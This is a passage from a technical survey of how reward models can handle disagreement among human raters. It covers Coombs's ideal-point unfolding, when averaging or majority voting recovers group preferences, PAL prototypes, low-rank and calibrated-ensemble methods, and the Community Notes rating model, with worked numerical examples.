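Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which this works even when tastes differ. Suppose each rater's value for a response is the response's average value across raters plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the pooled fit ranks the responses by their average values. Raters can disagree a lot under this condition, but it rules out responses that divide them more than other responses do, such as the blunt reply to the poet.

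How much people disagree also depends on the pair. Suppose each rater's value for each response deviates independently from the average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If two responses' average values differ by 3, 98% of raters will prefer the one with the higher average. If they differ by 0.3, only 58% will. The raters are equally varied in both cases, but in the first their differences rarely change which response they prefer. As models improve and poor responses become rarer, more comparisons will resemble the second case.

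Differences between raters have less effect on results that average over many responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the pairs, and the two groups of raters also disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order. This supports pooling when the aim is to rank a handful of models. The support is weaker for longer lists, because the same difference in labels would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. It is also weaker for training a reward model, which has to score individual responses, because the groups disagreed at that level.

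The defence also depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs. Clearer instructions can fix the first kind of disagreement. For the second kind, instructions can make raters apply the developer's standard, but then the labels no longer measure the raters' own preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that it is unclear what a pooled label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable.

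Most datasets can't show whether raters disagree because their standards differ or because some of them made mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that it could not separate the two with three raters per post. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in a pair, but each rater gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Three raters will then split two to one on 48% of pairs. They will split just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 20% of people prefer the other response.

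Retests like those described earlier can help separate the two explanations, since a rater with a firm preference should repeat her answer. Her answers to different pairs also help. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can never reveal the mix of preferences in a population, but that two are enough under mild conditions. Using this result requires a dataset that records which rater gave each label, and a model of how raters' preferences can differ.

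## Ideal points: raters who share a space but want different things

One of the oldest models of how preferences differ gives each rater a favourite position in a space that everyone shares. Clyde Coombs, a mathematical psychologist, began developing it in 1948 and 1949. Tversky (1992) recalls in the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* that Coombs was dissatisfied with methods like Thurstone's because they relied on strong assumptions that researchers mostly could not check. Coombs wanted to start only from the order in which people rank things.

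In his model, every response and every rater is a point. A rater's ideal point is the position she would like best, whether or not any response lies there, and she prefers A to B if and only if A is closer to it. Two raters can therefore rank the same responses in opposite orders without either making a mistake. The model is still restrictive, because all the raters and responses have to fit into one space. De Leeuw calls it perhaps the dominant model for measuring preferences and attitudes (*Multidimensional Unfolding*, 2005).

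### Which rankings a line allows

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to one question, and they differ only in length. A has 50 words, B has 100, C has 200 and D has 400. A rater whose ideal length is 60 words ranks them A, B, C, D, and one whose ideal is 1,000 words ranks them in reverse. For any pair, raters switch from preferring the shorter answer to preferring the longer one when their ideal length passes the midpoint, which is 75 words for A and B. The four answers form six pairs, and their six midpoints divide the range of ideal lengths into seven intervals. Raters in the same interval rank the answers the same way.

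| Ideal length in words | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Under 75 | A, B, C, D |
| 75 to 125 | B, A, C, D |
| 125 to 150 | B, C, A, D |
| 150 to 225 | C, B, A, D |
| 225 to 250 | C, B, D, A |
| 250 to 300 | C, D, B, A |
| Over 300 | D, C, B, A |

The other 17 of the 24 rankings cannot occur. For example, nobody ranks them D, A, C, B, because no ideal length is closer to both extremes than to the answers between them. In general, of any three responses on a line, the middle one is never ranked last.

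The spacing of the answers affects only one of the seven rankings. As van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993) shows in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, if the gap between A and B were larger than the gap between C and D, the middle ranking in the table would be B, C, D, A instead of C, B, A, D. A rater who gives the ranking C, B, A, D therefore shows that 50 and 100 words seem closer together to her than 200 and 400, even though she gave no numbers. If she judged length by ratios, the two gaps would be equal, because each is a doubling, and she would give neither ranking.

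Coombs called his method *unfolding*. We can picture the line as a strip of paper folded at a rater's ideal point. Reading outwards from the fold gives her ranking. Researchers have only the rankings and must work out which line could have produced them all. A single ranking fits more than one line, a difficulty that Hettmansperger and Thomas discuss in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*. Four responses can lie along a line in 12 different orders, if an order and its reverse count as the same, and any single ranking fits four of them.

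In an example from van Schuur (1985), in *Techniques for secondary analysis*, psychologists ranked four statements about what shapes people, which stressed environment, understanding of one's situation, emotions and inborn characteristics. They gave six different rankings, all of which fit a line from nurture to nature with the statements in that order. Six different rankings drawn at random would all fit the same line, out of the 12 possible, at most about once in 400 times. But van Schuur warns that data this clean usually come from textbooks, and that most real data contain rankings that can't all fit one line.

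### Why a low rating is ambiguous

The earlier models of ratings, which psychometricians call *dominance* models, assume that a response with a higher latent score tends to get higher ratings from everyone. They suit qualities such as accuracy, where nobody wants less. Tversky gives the examples of money, which people want more of, and pain, which they want less of. He contrasts these with temperature, where people usually prefer a point between the extremes but differ over which one.

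In a dominance model, a low rating can only mean that the response has too little of the quality, but in an ideal-point model it can also mean that the response has too much. A rater who wants 200 words may give a 3 to both a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer. A dominance model scores the two answers the same, although she wants the first to be longer and the second shorter. If a second rater wants 400 words and gives these answers a 1 and a 4, the averages are 2 and 3.5. A reward model trained on those averages learns that longer is better, which is true for only one of the two raters.

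A rating measures how far a response is from the rater's ideal length, but not in which direction. Pairwise choices also give the direction if the lengths are known. If a rater chooses B over A, her ideal length must be above 75 words, and if she also chooses B over C, it must be below 150. A developer who collects ratings could easily get the direction by also asking whether the response was too short or too long.

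Dominance methods can also find a quality that isn't there. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that explain the correlations in a set of data. Coombs proposed, with Richard Kao, that if rankings come from an ideal-point space with r dimensions, a factor analysis of the correlations between raters will find r + 1 (Coombs and Kao, in *On a Connection Between Factor Analysis and Multidimensional Unfolding*, describe the argument). With squared distances, it is easy to see where the extra one comes from. Let y be a response's position on a line and a the rater's ideal point. Then

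−(y − a)² = 2ay − y² − a²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cannot affect a ranking. The other two depend on y and y², and a method that only adds up separate qualities needs one dimension for each. A researcher might then name the second dimension "moderation", for example, when it is only the square of the first.

The two kinds of model make the same predictions when every rater's ideal point lies beyond the same end of the range of available responses. If every rater's ideal length is at least 500 words and no answer has more than 400, every rater prefers the longer answer. A reward model trained on those choices could keep rewarding length well past the point where raters would start to prefer shorter answers.

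### The average of many ideal points

Under certain conditions, a single score can describe raters as a group, even when they have different ideal points and so disagree about which response is best.

Let rater i's utility, meaning how much she values a response, be minus the squared distance from her ideal point a_i:

u_i(y) = −|y − a_i|²

Let w_i be her share of the total, so that the shares add up to 1, and let ā = Σ w_i a_i be the mean ideal point. We can split the distance into two parts:

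y − a_i = (y − ā) + (ā − a_i)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. When we average over raters, the product disappears, because the deviations of the ideal points from their own mean average to zero. What remains is

Σ w_i u_i(y) = −|y − ā|² − Σ w_i |a_i − ā|²

The last term measures how spread out the raters' ideal points are. It is the same for every response, so it does not affect their ranking. The group's average utility therefore ranks responses exactly as a single rater with ideal point ā would, however much the raters disagree.

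Suppose a casual answer is at −1 on the line, a neutral one at 0 and a formal one at +1. The ideal point is −1 for 60% of raters and +1 for the other 40%.

| Response | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual (−1) | 0 | −4 | −1.6 |
| Neutral (0) | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Formal (+1) | −4 | 0 | −2.4 |

The mean ideal point is −0.2, so the neutral answer has the highest average score, even though it is nobody's favourite and 60% of raters prefer the casual answer. Those raters each score the neutral answer one unit lower than the casual one, while the others each score it three units higher.

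### Conditions for averaging

The derivation requires all raters to agree on each response's position, that is, on what the response is like, though they may like different things. Van Schuur illustrates the distinction by contrasting the question of whether gentlemen prefer blondes with the question of whether Marilyn is blonde. If one rater finds a reply tactful and another finds it evasive, the reply has two positions, and the spread term is no longer the same for every response. When such disagreements are unrelated to what raters want, they lower the scores of the responses that raters perceive differently.

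Raters must also measure distance in the same way, which in more than one dimension means agreeing on how much weight each dimension gets. Suppose two raters judge answers on length and formality, each scaled from 0 to 1. The first wants a short, casual answer (0, 0) and gives length nine times the weight of formality. The second wants a long, formal answer (1, 1) and gives formality nine times the weight of length. At the mean of their ideal points (0.5, 0.5), each has a utility of −2.5. A short, formal answer at (0.1, 0.9) gives each of them −0.9. Average utility still has a single peak, but the peak is at (0.1, 0.9), far from the mean of the ideal points, because each rater gets most of what she wants there on the scale she weights more heavily. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) call it a strong assumption that any known distance between a model's internal representations matches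 people's sense of similarity.

Another condition is that utility falls with the *square* of the distance. With plain distance, the averages in the formality example would be −0.8 for the casual answer, −1.0 for the neutral one and −1.2 for the formal one, so the casual answer would win. The neutral answer wins under squared distance because the second step away from a rater's ideal lowers her utility three times as much as the first.

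Coombs had an argument for something close to a quadratic loss. As Tversky reports, he held that good things satiate while bad things escalate. For length, each extra sentence would add less useful information than the one before, while the burden of reading would grow at an increasing rate. The difference between benefit and burden has one peak, and each further step away from it reduces a rater's satisfaction by more than the last. However, this doesn't make the loss exactly quadratic, or make 100 words too many as bad as 100 too few. The argument may also fail far from the peak. If raters accept anything within half a unit of their ideal point and dislike everything else equally, the neutral answer satisfies nobody and the casual one satisfies 60%.

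Finally, averaging assumes that one unit of utility means the same for every rater, and that the same mix of raters contributes to each response's average. If the 40% cared twice as much about formality as the others, the best position would move from −0.2 to about +0.14. Pairwise choices alone can't show whether they care more, because they don't separate how strongly raters prefer a response from how consistently they choose.

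### How noise can change the winner

The averages above are utilities, and a reward model trained on choices never observes those. Suppose raters compare the casual answer with the neutral one, and logistic noise affects their choices as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each of the 60% gains 1 from the casual answer and chooses it with probability σ(1), or 73%. Each of the 40% loses 3 and chooses it with probability σ(−3), or about 5%. The pooled share is

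0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.458

so the casual answer wins about 46% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer it. The table repeats the calculation with utilities three times as large, which has the same effect as cutting the noise to a third. It also shows which response gets the top score when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all three pairs.

| Utilities | Casual over neutral, the 60% | Casual over neutral, the 40% | Pooled | Top score |
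|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 73.1% | 4.7% | 45.8% | Neutral |
| Three times as large | 95.3% | 0.01% | 57.2% | Casual |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% | Casual |

The majority label for this pair switches when utilities reach about 1.6 times their original size. This happens only because raters have become more consistent, as their ideal points and the group sizes have not changed.

This happens because noise lets strength of preference affect the count. A rater who barely prefers the casual answer will often choose the neutral one by accident, while a rater who strongly dislikes the casual answer almost never chooses it. For small differences z, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so with very noisy raters the pooled share is close to

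1/2 + (difference in average utility) / 4

and the choices favour the response with the higher average. With very consistent raters, every preference counts equally however weak it is, and the majority wins.

Quality control can therefore change what a reward model learns. If a project asked raters the same question five times and kept each rater's most common answer, the casual answer would win 53% of the time instead of 46%, assuming independent errors. Keeping only the most consistent raters could have a similar effect. A developer might see more reliable labels and not notice that the reward model now scores the majority's favourite above the compromise.

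Making raters careless would be an odd response. With utilities a tenth as large as in the table, the casual answer would win 48.5% of the time, and telling that reliably from an even split would take more than 4,000 choices about this one pair. Noise also reveals strength of preference only if it is the same for every rater. A developer who wants the average is better off asking raters how strongly they feel, even though their scales are difficult to compare.

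### Majorities on a line and in two dimensions

The economist Duncan Black showed that majority choices never form a cycle if every rater's preferences are *single-peaked* on the same line. A rater's preferences are single-peaked if her liking for the responses rises to one peak along the line and then falls. This is a weaker assumption than squared distances, because her liking can fall at any rate, and at different rates on the two sides.

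Suppose three responses lie on a line, with M between L and R, and a majority prefers L to M. None of these raters can rank M last, so they all rank R last and therefore prefer L to R. This rules out a cycle in which L beats M, M beats R and R beats L. The same argument with L and R swapped rules out the cycle in the other direction.

When an odd number of raters judge by distance on a shared line, the majority order is that of the median rater, whose ideal point is in the middle. The midpoint between any two responses separates the raters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The median rater's side always has more than half the raters, so the majority agrees with her about every pair. Van Blokland-Vogelesang credits this result to Coombs and to Leo Goodman, both in 1954. If preferences are single-peaked but don't follow distance, the median rater's favourite still wins, though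 the majority may order the other responses differently from her.

The average and the majority thus lead to different points on the line. In the formality example, the mean ideal point is −0.2 and the median is −1. If the 40% wanted extremely formal answers, with an ideal point of +5, the mean would rise to 1.4 and the median would stay at −1. A few extreme raters can shift the mean a lot, but the median doesn't depend on how far away a minority is.

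A pooled reward model can fail to learn the majority order even when that order is consistent. The replies to the poet in the previous section lie on a line from blunt to very gentle, and both groups' rankings are single-peaked on that line. The majority order is A, B, C, but the pooled fit put B first.

In two dimensions, there may not even be a consistent order. In this example, a response's horizontal position represents its caution and its vertical position represents its length. The table shows the squared distance from each of three raters to each of three responses.

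| Rater's ideal point | A at (0, 0) | B at (4, 0) | C at (2, 3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 10 | A, B, C |
| (4, 1) | 17 | 1 | 8 | B, C, A |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Average | 9.3 | 9.3 | 6.3 | |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each response comes last for one rater, so none can lie between the other two on a line. C has the highest average utility because its average squared distance from the raters' ideal points is smallest, and it is also the closest to the mean ideal point, (2, 1.33). But without noise, the choices form a pure cycle, so a reward model trained on the pooled choices would score all three responses equally.

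Raters on a line can be divided into two halves in only one way, at the median rater. In a plane, they can be halved by a line in any direction, and these lines rarely all meet at one point. A response can beat every possible rival only if it lies on all of them. If three raters are at the corners of a triangle, any response inside it loses to one slightly nearer a side, because moving straight towards that side brings the response closer to the two raters at its ends.

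Cycles may still be uncommon in practice. Feld and Grofman note in *Partial Single-Peakedness* that they do not appear to be a real problem for group decisions, although some may go undetected. They also discuss a 1969 simulation by Richard Niemi, who drew rankings of three options at random. The majority order was more likely to be consistent when the group was larger and when a larger share of the rankings was single-peaked. That is encouraging for large groups of raters who mostly agree on how responses are arranged along a line, but a reward model has to rank far more than three responses.

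### Which qualities form a line

Length, caution and formality are good candidates for an ideal-point model because an answer can have too little or too much of each, and people can usually agree on which of two answers has more. The ideal length also depends on the prompt. The same rater may want five words for the capital of France and 500 for the causes of a war, so a scale for length makes sense within one prompt, or if it measures length relative to what the question needs.

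It is less certain that an ideal point can describe what people want on caution. A user who asks about the dose of a medicine may want either a full answer or a clear refusal, and find a vague half-answer worse than both. No ideal point on a line from full answer to refusal can produce that ranking, because it puts both ends above the middle. Other differences between responses, such as whether they are in French, Spanish or English, have no middle at all.

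Most real responses differ in several ways. If the longer answers also contain more errors, a rater who wants long answers may still choose short ones. Van Schuur argues that researchers should not automatically add dimensions to account for such differences. One can study a chair's size, for example, without studying its colour or weight. He also points out that people may apply their criteria one after another rather than weighing them together, for example by picking out the accurate responses and then ranking them by length. A model that combines every quality into one distance would describe such a rater badly.

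The choice of dimensions can matter as much as their number. Coombs and his wife Lolagene, a demographer, studied how many children people in many countries wanted, and of which sex. Tversky reports that preferences varied greatly between cultures, but in every country an ideal number of children and an ideal balance of the sexes described them better than separate ideals for boys and girls. Chatbot raters might similarly have an ideal total length and an ideal share of caveats, rather than separate ideal word counts for the caveats and the rest of the response.

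A line can fit the data simply because no possible data could have ruled it out. Van Schuur notes that ruling out a line takes at least three responses, since the rankings that don't fit a line all put a middle response last. When a rater sees only two responses to a prompt, either choice fits. Datasets with one pair per prompt can therefore rule out a line only if researchers also assume that each rater's ideal point stays the same across prompts.

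## Estimating a shared space and each rater's place in it

Coombs had several people rank the same few responses. Reward-model datasets rarely contain such rankings, so a network has to estimate each response's position from its text. Chen and colleagues use such a network in PAL, a reward model that places every rater in a shared space.

### How PAL works

PAL starts from the list of numbers that an existing language model produces from a prompt and a response. A second network, f, which is the same for all raters, turns these numbers into a position in a new space. Training adjusts f so that distances in that space predict what raters choose.

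Estimating a separate ideal point for each rater would take many choices from each of them. PAL instead learns K *prototypes*, p₁ to p_K, which are typical ideal points, and describes rater i as a mix of them:

a_i = w_i1 p₁ + … + w_iK p_K

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so with two prototypes a single number describes a rater. In Model A, the simpler of PAL's two versions, the score of response y to prompt x for rater i is

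r_i(x, y) = −|f(x, y) − f(a_i)|²

If rater i chooses y₁ over y₂, the logistic version of the loss is

loss = −log σ[r_i(x, y₁) − r_i(x, y₂)]

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the scores depend on the rater. Training on each choice updates the map and prototypes, which all raters share, and the weights of the rater who made the choice.

Suppose f places a casual answer at −1, a neutral one at 0 and a formal one at +1, and the prototypes are at −1 and +1. A rater with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on them has an ideal point of −0.4. Her squared distances to the three answers are 0.36, 0.16 and 1.96, so she chooses the neutral answer over the casual one 55% of the time and over the formal one 86% of the time.

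The averaging result from the previous section also applies to a single rater. A rater with 70% weight on the first prototype and 30% on the second ranks answers as a group would by average utility if 70% of its members had the first prototype as their ideal point and 30% had the second. PAL mixes the prototypes before applying f, so this match is exact only if f is linear. So when every prototype favours one response over another, every rater must too. PAL cannot describe someone who wants an answer more formal than the most formal prototype, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

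### Placing a new rater

When a new rater arrives, PAL keeps the map and the prototypes fixed and estimates only her weights. In the example, suppose she makes no mistakes. If she chooses the neutral answer over both the casual and formal ones, her ideal point is between −0.5 and 0.5. If she then chooses the casual answer over the formal one, her ideal point is between −0.5 and 0, so her weight on the casual prototype is between 0.5 and 0.75. Real choices contain mistakes, so PAL finds the weights that minimise the loss. Before she has made any choices, the average of the known raters can stand in for her.

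PAL needs enough prototypes to represent the differences between its raters. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues created 100 raters from three true prototypes, with 100 choices each. PAL predicted new choices with 72.2% accuracy using one prototype, 84.0% using two and 91.3% using three. The single prototype landed near the centre of the three true ones, as expected from the averaging result. But extra prototypes also require more data. Chen and colleagues warn in an earlier preprint that modelling differences between raters can reduce accuracy when each rater has made too few choices.

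### Ideal points that depend on the prompt

In Model A, a rater keeps the same ideal point for every prompt. That is awkward for qualities such as length, where what she wants depends on the question, although f also reads the prompt and could learn to allow for this. Model B makes the ideal itself depend on the prompt. Each prototype becomes a function g_k that reads the prompt and returns a direction, and the score is

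r_i(x, y) = f(y) · [w_i1 g₁(x) + … + w_iK g_K(x)]

The dot stands for the inner product, which is larger when two directions agree more closely. Model B places all responses on a sphere, so ranking them by inner product gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

In Model A, a rater halfway between the casual and formal prototypes wants a moderate amount of formality. In Model B, if the two prototypes point in opposite directions, an even mix cancels out, so the rater doesn't care about formality and gives every answer the same score. Chen and colleagues recommend Model B as the more reliable default because Model A took more effort to train well.

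### How well PAL predicts choices

Chen and colleagues' main test on text uses the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project, but replaces the raters' choices with artificial preferences. The training data contain the ten raters who had labelled the most pairs. A majority always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one. Another 31 raters, 70% of whom prefer longer summaries, serve as new raters, and PAL receives ten choices from each. The baselines are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which assumes everybody has the same preferences, and P-DPO, a version of DPO that learns an adjustment for each rater in the training data.

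| Method | Raters in the training data | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL Model B, one prototype | 60.0% | |
| PAL Model A, two prototypes | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL Model B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

These PAL models have about 350 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for the baselines. With two prototypes, PAL can separate two opposed groups, which is impossible with a single score.

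PAL's 36-point lead over P-DPO on new raters is less impressive than it looks, partly because P-DPO treats every new rater as average and so made no use of the ten choices that PAL received. If the new raters supplied equal numbers of pairs, always picking the longer summary would have been right about 70% of the time, well above both baselines. The task is also very easy for personalisation, since one error-free choice between summaries of different lengths is enough to identify a rater's group. Real raters don't each follow a single rule, and nobody knows in advance that they fall into exactly two groups.

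The results for images are similar. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated pictures, Model B reached 70.0% on test pairs that did not overlap with the training data. PickScore, an existing reward model trained on the same choices, reached 68.0% with over 150 times as many trained parameters. But Chen and colleagues note that PAL can beat existing models here even with one prototype, so this gain doesn't come from modelling differences between raters. PAL had a large advantage only after they added such differences themselves, by tinting some of the pictures and assigning half the raters a preference for warm colours and the other half a preference for cool ones. It then reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a model with a single preference.

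### When a rubric removes the differences

The researchers had to create these differences because they found few in the original labels. When they trained Model A on the raters' own choices between Reddit summaries in the preprint, its accuracy for raters in the training data stayed between 60.7% and 61.0% with anywhere from one to ten prototypes.

Their explanation is that the labelling project had already removed the differences. Stiennon and colleagues trained raters to apply the researchers' standard and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Pick-a-Pic raters also had criteria to follow, and different users agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had labelled. In the validation and test sets, they agreed on all 2,714 such pairs. At the training set's rate, they would have disagreed on about 150 of those, so someone probably filtered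 the pairs.

The explanation is plausible, but the flat accuracy on the summaries is weak evidence for it. The model used a small network on top of a language model that training left unchanged, and predicted choices less well than a reward model from Stiennon and colleagues, which reached 65.8%. A model that misses much of what raters have in common could also miss how they differ. The published paper's results with artificial length preferences show a sign of this. With two prototypes, the same kind of small Model A reached only 52.9% on one language model and 73.0% on another, even though the two groups had exactly opposite preferences.

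### Low-rank and latent-variable reward models

Other personalised reward models also combine a shared part with a small part for each rater, but without ideal points. *Reward factorisation* writes the score as

r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a short list of features that a network computes from the prompt and response, and w_i is rater i's list of weights. Models with *shared reward features* have the same form. This structure is low-rank, meaning that a table with a row for every rater and a column for every response can be rebuilt from a few numbers per row and a few per column.

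PAL's Model B is a special case in which the K features are the scores that the K prototypes would give, and each rater's weights must be positive and add up to 1. Without that restriction, a rater's weight on a feature can be negative, so a single feature for length can describe both raters who like long answers and raters who dislike them, where PAL needs two prototypes. But when a new rater has made only a few choices, the restriction helps by keeping her within the range of known tastes.

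*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the low-rank restriction to the parameters of all the raters' reward models taken together, rather than to the scores. This avoids assuming that everyone shares one set of features, while still letting raters with little data benefit from the others' labels.

*Variational preference learning* is a latent-variable method. An encoder network takes a set of choices by one rater and estimates a list of numbers that summarises her taste. The reward model takes this list as input along with the prompt and response. Placing a new rater requires no further training, only running the encoder on her choices. The encoder also gives a range of plausible values for the numbers, which should stay wide when the choices contain little information about her taste. The numbers need not act as weights or as an ideal point, so the method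 can describe more complicated differences between raters, but they are harder to interpret.

### What choices can identify

Fitting any of these models requires knowing which choices came from the same rater. Suppose half of all raters choose a casual answer over a formal one, and half choose a short answer over a long one. The raters who prefer casual answers might be the same ones who prefer short answers, or they might be the ones who prefer long answers. Both pairs split evenly in either case, so no number of anonymous labels can distinguish the two cases. Knowing how each rater chose on both pairs would distinguish them.

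Even with unlimited choices from every rater, some features of the space remain arbitrary. Rotating all the responses and ideal points together preserves every distance, so it changes no prediction. If one axis measures length and another formality, a rotated version whose axes each mix the two fits equally well. In reward factorisation, multiplying a feature by a constant and dividing every rater's weight on it by the same constant also leaves predictions unchanged. Before calling an axis "formality", an analyst therefore has to look at the responses at either end and should check whether another rotation would suggest a different interpretation.

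Prototypes aren't unique either. If all raters have ideal points between −0.4 and 0.4, prototypes at −0.5 and 0.5 describe them as well as prototypes at −1 and 1. A rater at −0.4 has a weight of 0.9 on the lower prototype in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the weights do not measure how far she belongs to a real group of people.

### One distance measure from many raters

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study how many answers it takes to learn a shared distance and each rater's ideal point at the same time. In their model, every response already has d known features, such as its length and formality. The squared distance between response y and ideal point a_i is

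(y − a_i)ᵀ M (y − a_i)

The matrix M sets how much each feature counts and how features interact. All raters share M. The difficulty is that M and a_i are multiplied together, which makes them hard to estimate jointly. Canal and colleagues avoid this by defining v_i = −2Ma_i. The difference between the squared distances of two responses is then

y₁ᵀMy₁ − y₂ᵀMy₂ + (y₁ − y₂)ᵀv_i

and the unknowns M and v_i appear only in separate terms that add up. Once they are known, a_i follows, as long as M gives some weight to every direction in the space.

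M contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, and each rater's ideal point adds d more. If raters could report exactly how much nearer one response is than the other, N raters would each have to give, on average, at least

d + d(d + 1)/(2N)

answers. With ten features, a single rater would have to give 65 answers, but 55 raters would need only 11 each, ten for their own ideal point and one towards the shared distance. Canal and colleagues prove that a suitable set of pairs achieves this minimum. They also show that it takes at least 66 different responses in this case, and that the number grows with the square of the number of features.

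Real raters only say which response they prefer, and they make mistakes. The number of such choices needed for accurate predictions provably grows in the same way, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Estimating M and the ideal points, rather than just predicting choices, also requires assuming that the probability of a choice follows a known curve such as the logistic. The estimates then approach the true values as the number of choices grows, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens when there are many features.

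They tested the model on 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. Each colour had three known coordinates (lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow) on a scale designed so that equal distances look equally different. A distance learned from the choices predicted preferences much better than the scale's own distance did, and it depended mostly on lightness. So even a good measure of how different two things look can poorly predict how much people care about the difference.

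Canal and colleagues also fitted a separate distance for each person. The shared distance predicted slightly better when there were fewer than 20 choices per person, but the separate distances predicted better when there were many. If everyone had weighted the coordinates alike, the separate distances should eventually have predicted as well as the shared one but no better, so people probably gave lightness and hue somewhat different weights.

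For a language model's representation with 500 dimensions, these results would require at least 500 answers from each rater. PAL's prototypes are meant to avoid that. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed per rater grows with the number of prototypes instead of the number of dimensions, but only for a linear map and when the number of raters is at least on the order of the number of dimensions squared. With 500 dimensions, that suggests about 250,000 raters. The Reddit experiment had ten in its training data, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and its success must come from the simplicity of the task.

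### Matching the split without placing the raters

Many datasets don't record who gave each label. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that the raters' true mix of preferences can't then be recovered, and aim only to reproduce how raters divide on each pair. They train an ensemble of reward functions and give each one a weight. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of options A and B, the total weight of the reward functions that favour A equals the share of raters who prefer A.

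In the earlier example of replies to a poet, 60% of raters ranked the replies A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, are perfectly calibrated when weighted 0.6 and 0.4, whereas any single ranking gets the split between A and B wrong. A developer can train one language model for each reward function and let users pick a model, show them several answers side by side, or sample answers in proportion to the weights.

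Calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares, and Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed grows only in inverse proportion to the error allowed. This is because, if k reward functions are drawn at random from the raters' own, the expected squared error for a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of raters who prefer A. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. They also prove that if P differs from NP, as is widely conjectured, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for one prompt. In practice, they add reward functions one at a time, training each on the error that remains.

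They report that these ensembles were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function. This is easy to achieve when raters are divided. If 60% of raters prefer A, a single function that always picks A has a squared error of 0.16. An ensemble that gives equal weight to a function and its exact opposite has an error of 0.01, even though it contains no information about which response is better.

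The method also needs several labels per pair, since one label cannot show how raters split. With only a few labels, the measured error is still too high. If the population is evenly split and three raters label each pair, a perfect ensemble would appear to have an error of 0.083 simply because three raters can't divide evenly.

The table compares the methods that use pairwise choices.

| Method | Shared by all raters | Differs between raters | Labels needed |
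|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Map and prototypes | Weights on the prototypes | Several choices from each identified rater |
| Canal and colleagues | Distance between known features | Ideal point | At least d choices from each identified rater |
| Reward factorisation, shared reward features | Features of responses | Weights on the features | Several choices from each identified rater |
| Variational preference learning | Encoder and reward model | Numbers inferred from her choices | Sets of choices grouped by rater |
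| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | All the reward functions | Nothing is estimated per rater | Several labels per pair, with or without identities |

### Community Notes, a shared space built from ratings

The social network X uses a related model on ratings, for a different purpose. Its Community Notes feature lets users write notes that correct or add context to posts. Other users rate how helpful each note is, and a model decides from the ratings which notes to show to everyone. The predicted rating of note n by rater i is

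m + b_i + c_n + p_i q_n

Here m is the overall mean, b_i the rater's effect (how generous she is), c_n the note's effect, p_i the rater's position on a line and q_n the note's position on the same line. The product p_i q_n is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these numbers from the ratings alone, without data on the raters' politics or the meaning of the notes.

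X uses the note effect, not the average rating, to decide which notes to show. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the general mean is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Suppose also that 80% of raters have a position of +1 and the other 20% have −1.

| Note | Ratings from +1 | Ratings from −1 | Average | Note position | Note effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0 |
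| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 |

P has the higher average because its supporters outnumber its opponents. But the product accounts for all of P's approval, so P's note effect is zero. The product can't account for Q's moderate approval from both sides, so that approval goes into Q's note effect, and Q ranks higher.

The result depends on where zero is placed on the line. If we subtract 0.6 from every rater's position, giving 0.4 and −1.6, and raise P's note effect to 0.24, every predicted rating stays the same, but P now has a higher note effect than Q. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone which approval is one-sided. The model's penalty on large numbers, which is heavier for effects than for positions, determines which of these solutions is used. The penalty favours the first solution because that solution explains as much as possible by positions, but it doesn't guarantee that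 a small group counts as much as a large one.

The formula is also closely related to ideal points, because minus the squared distance splits into a product of the two positions, a term for the note (−y²) and a term for the rater, as in the previous section. If raters judged notes by quality minus squared distance, the note effect would be the note's quality minus y². The note effect alone then wouldn't show whether a note did well because it is good or because it is close to the middle.

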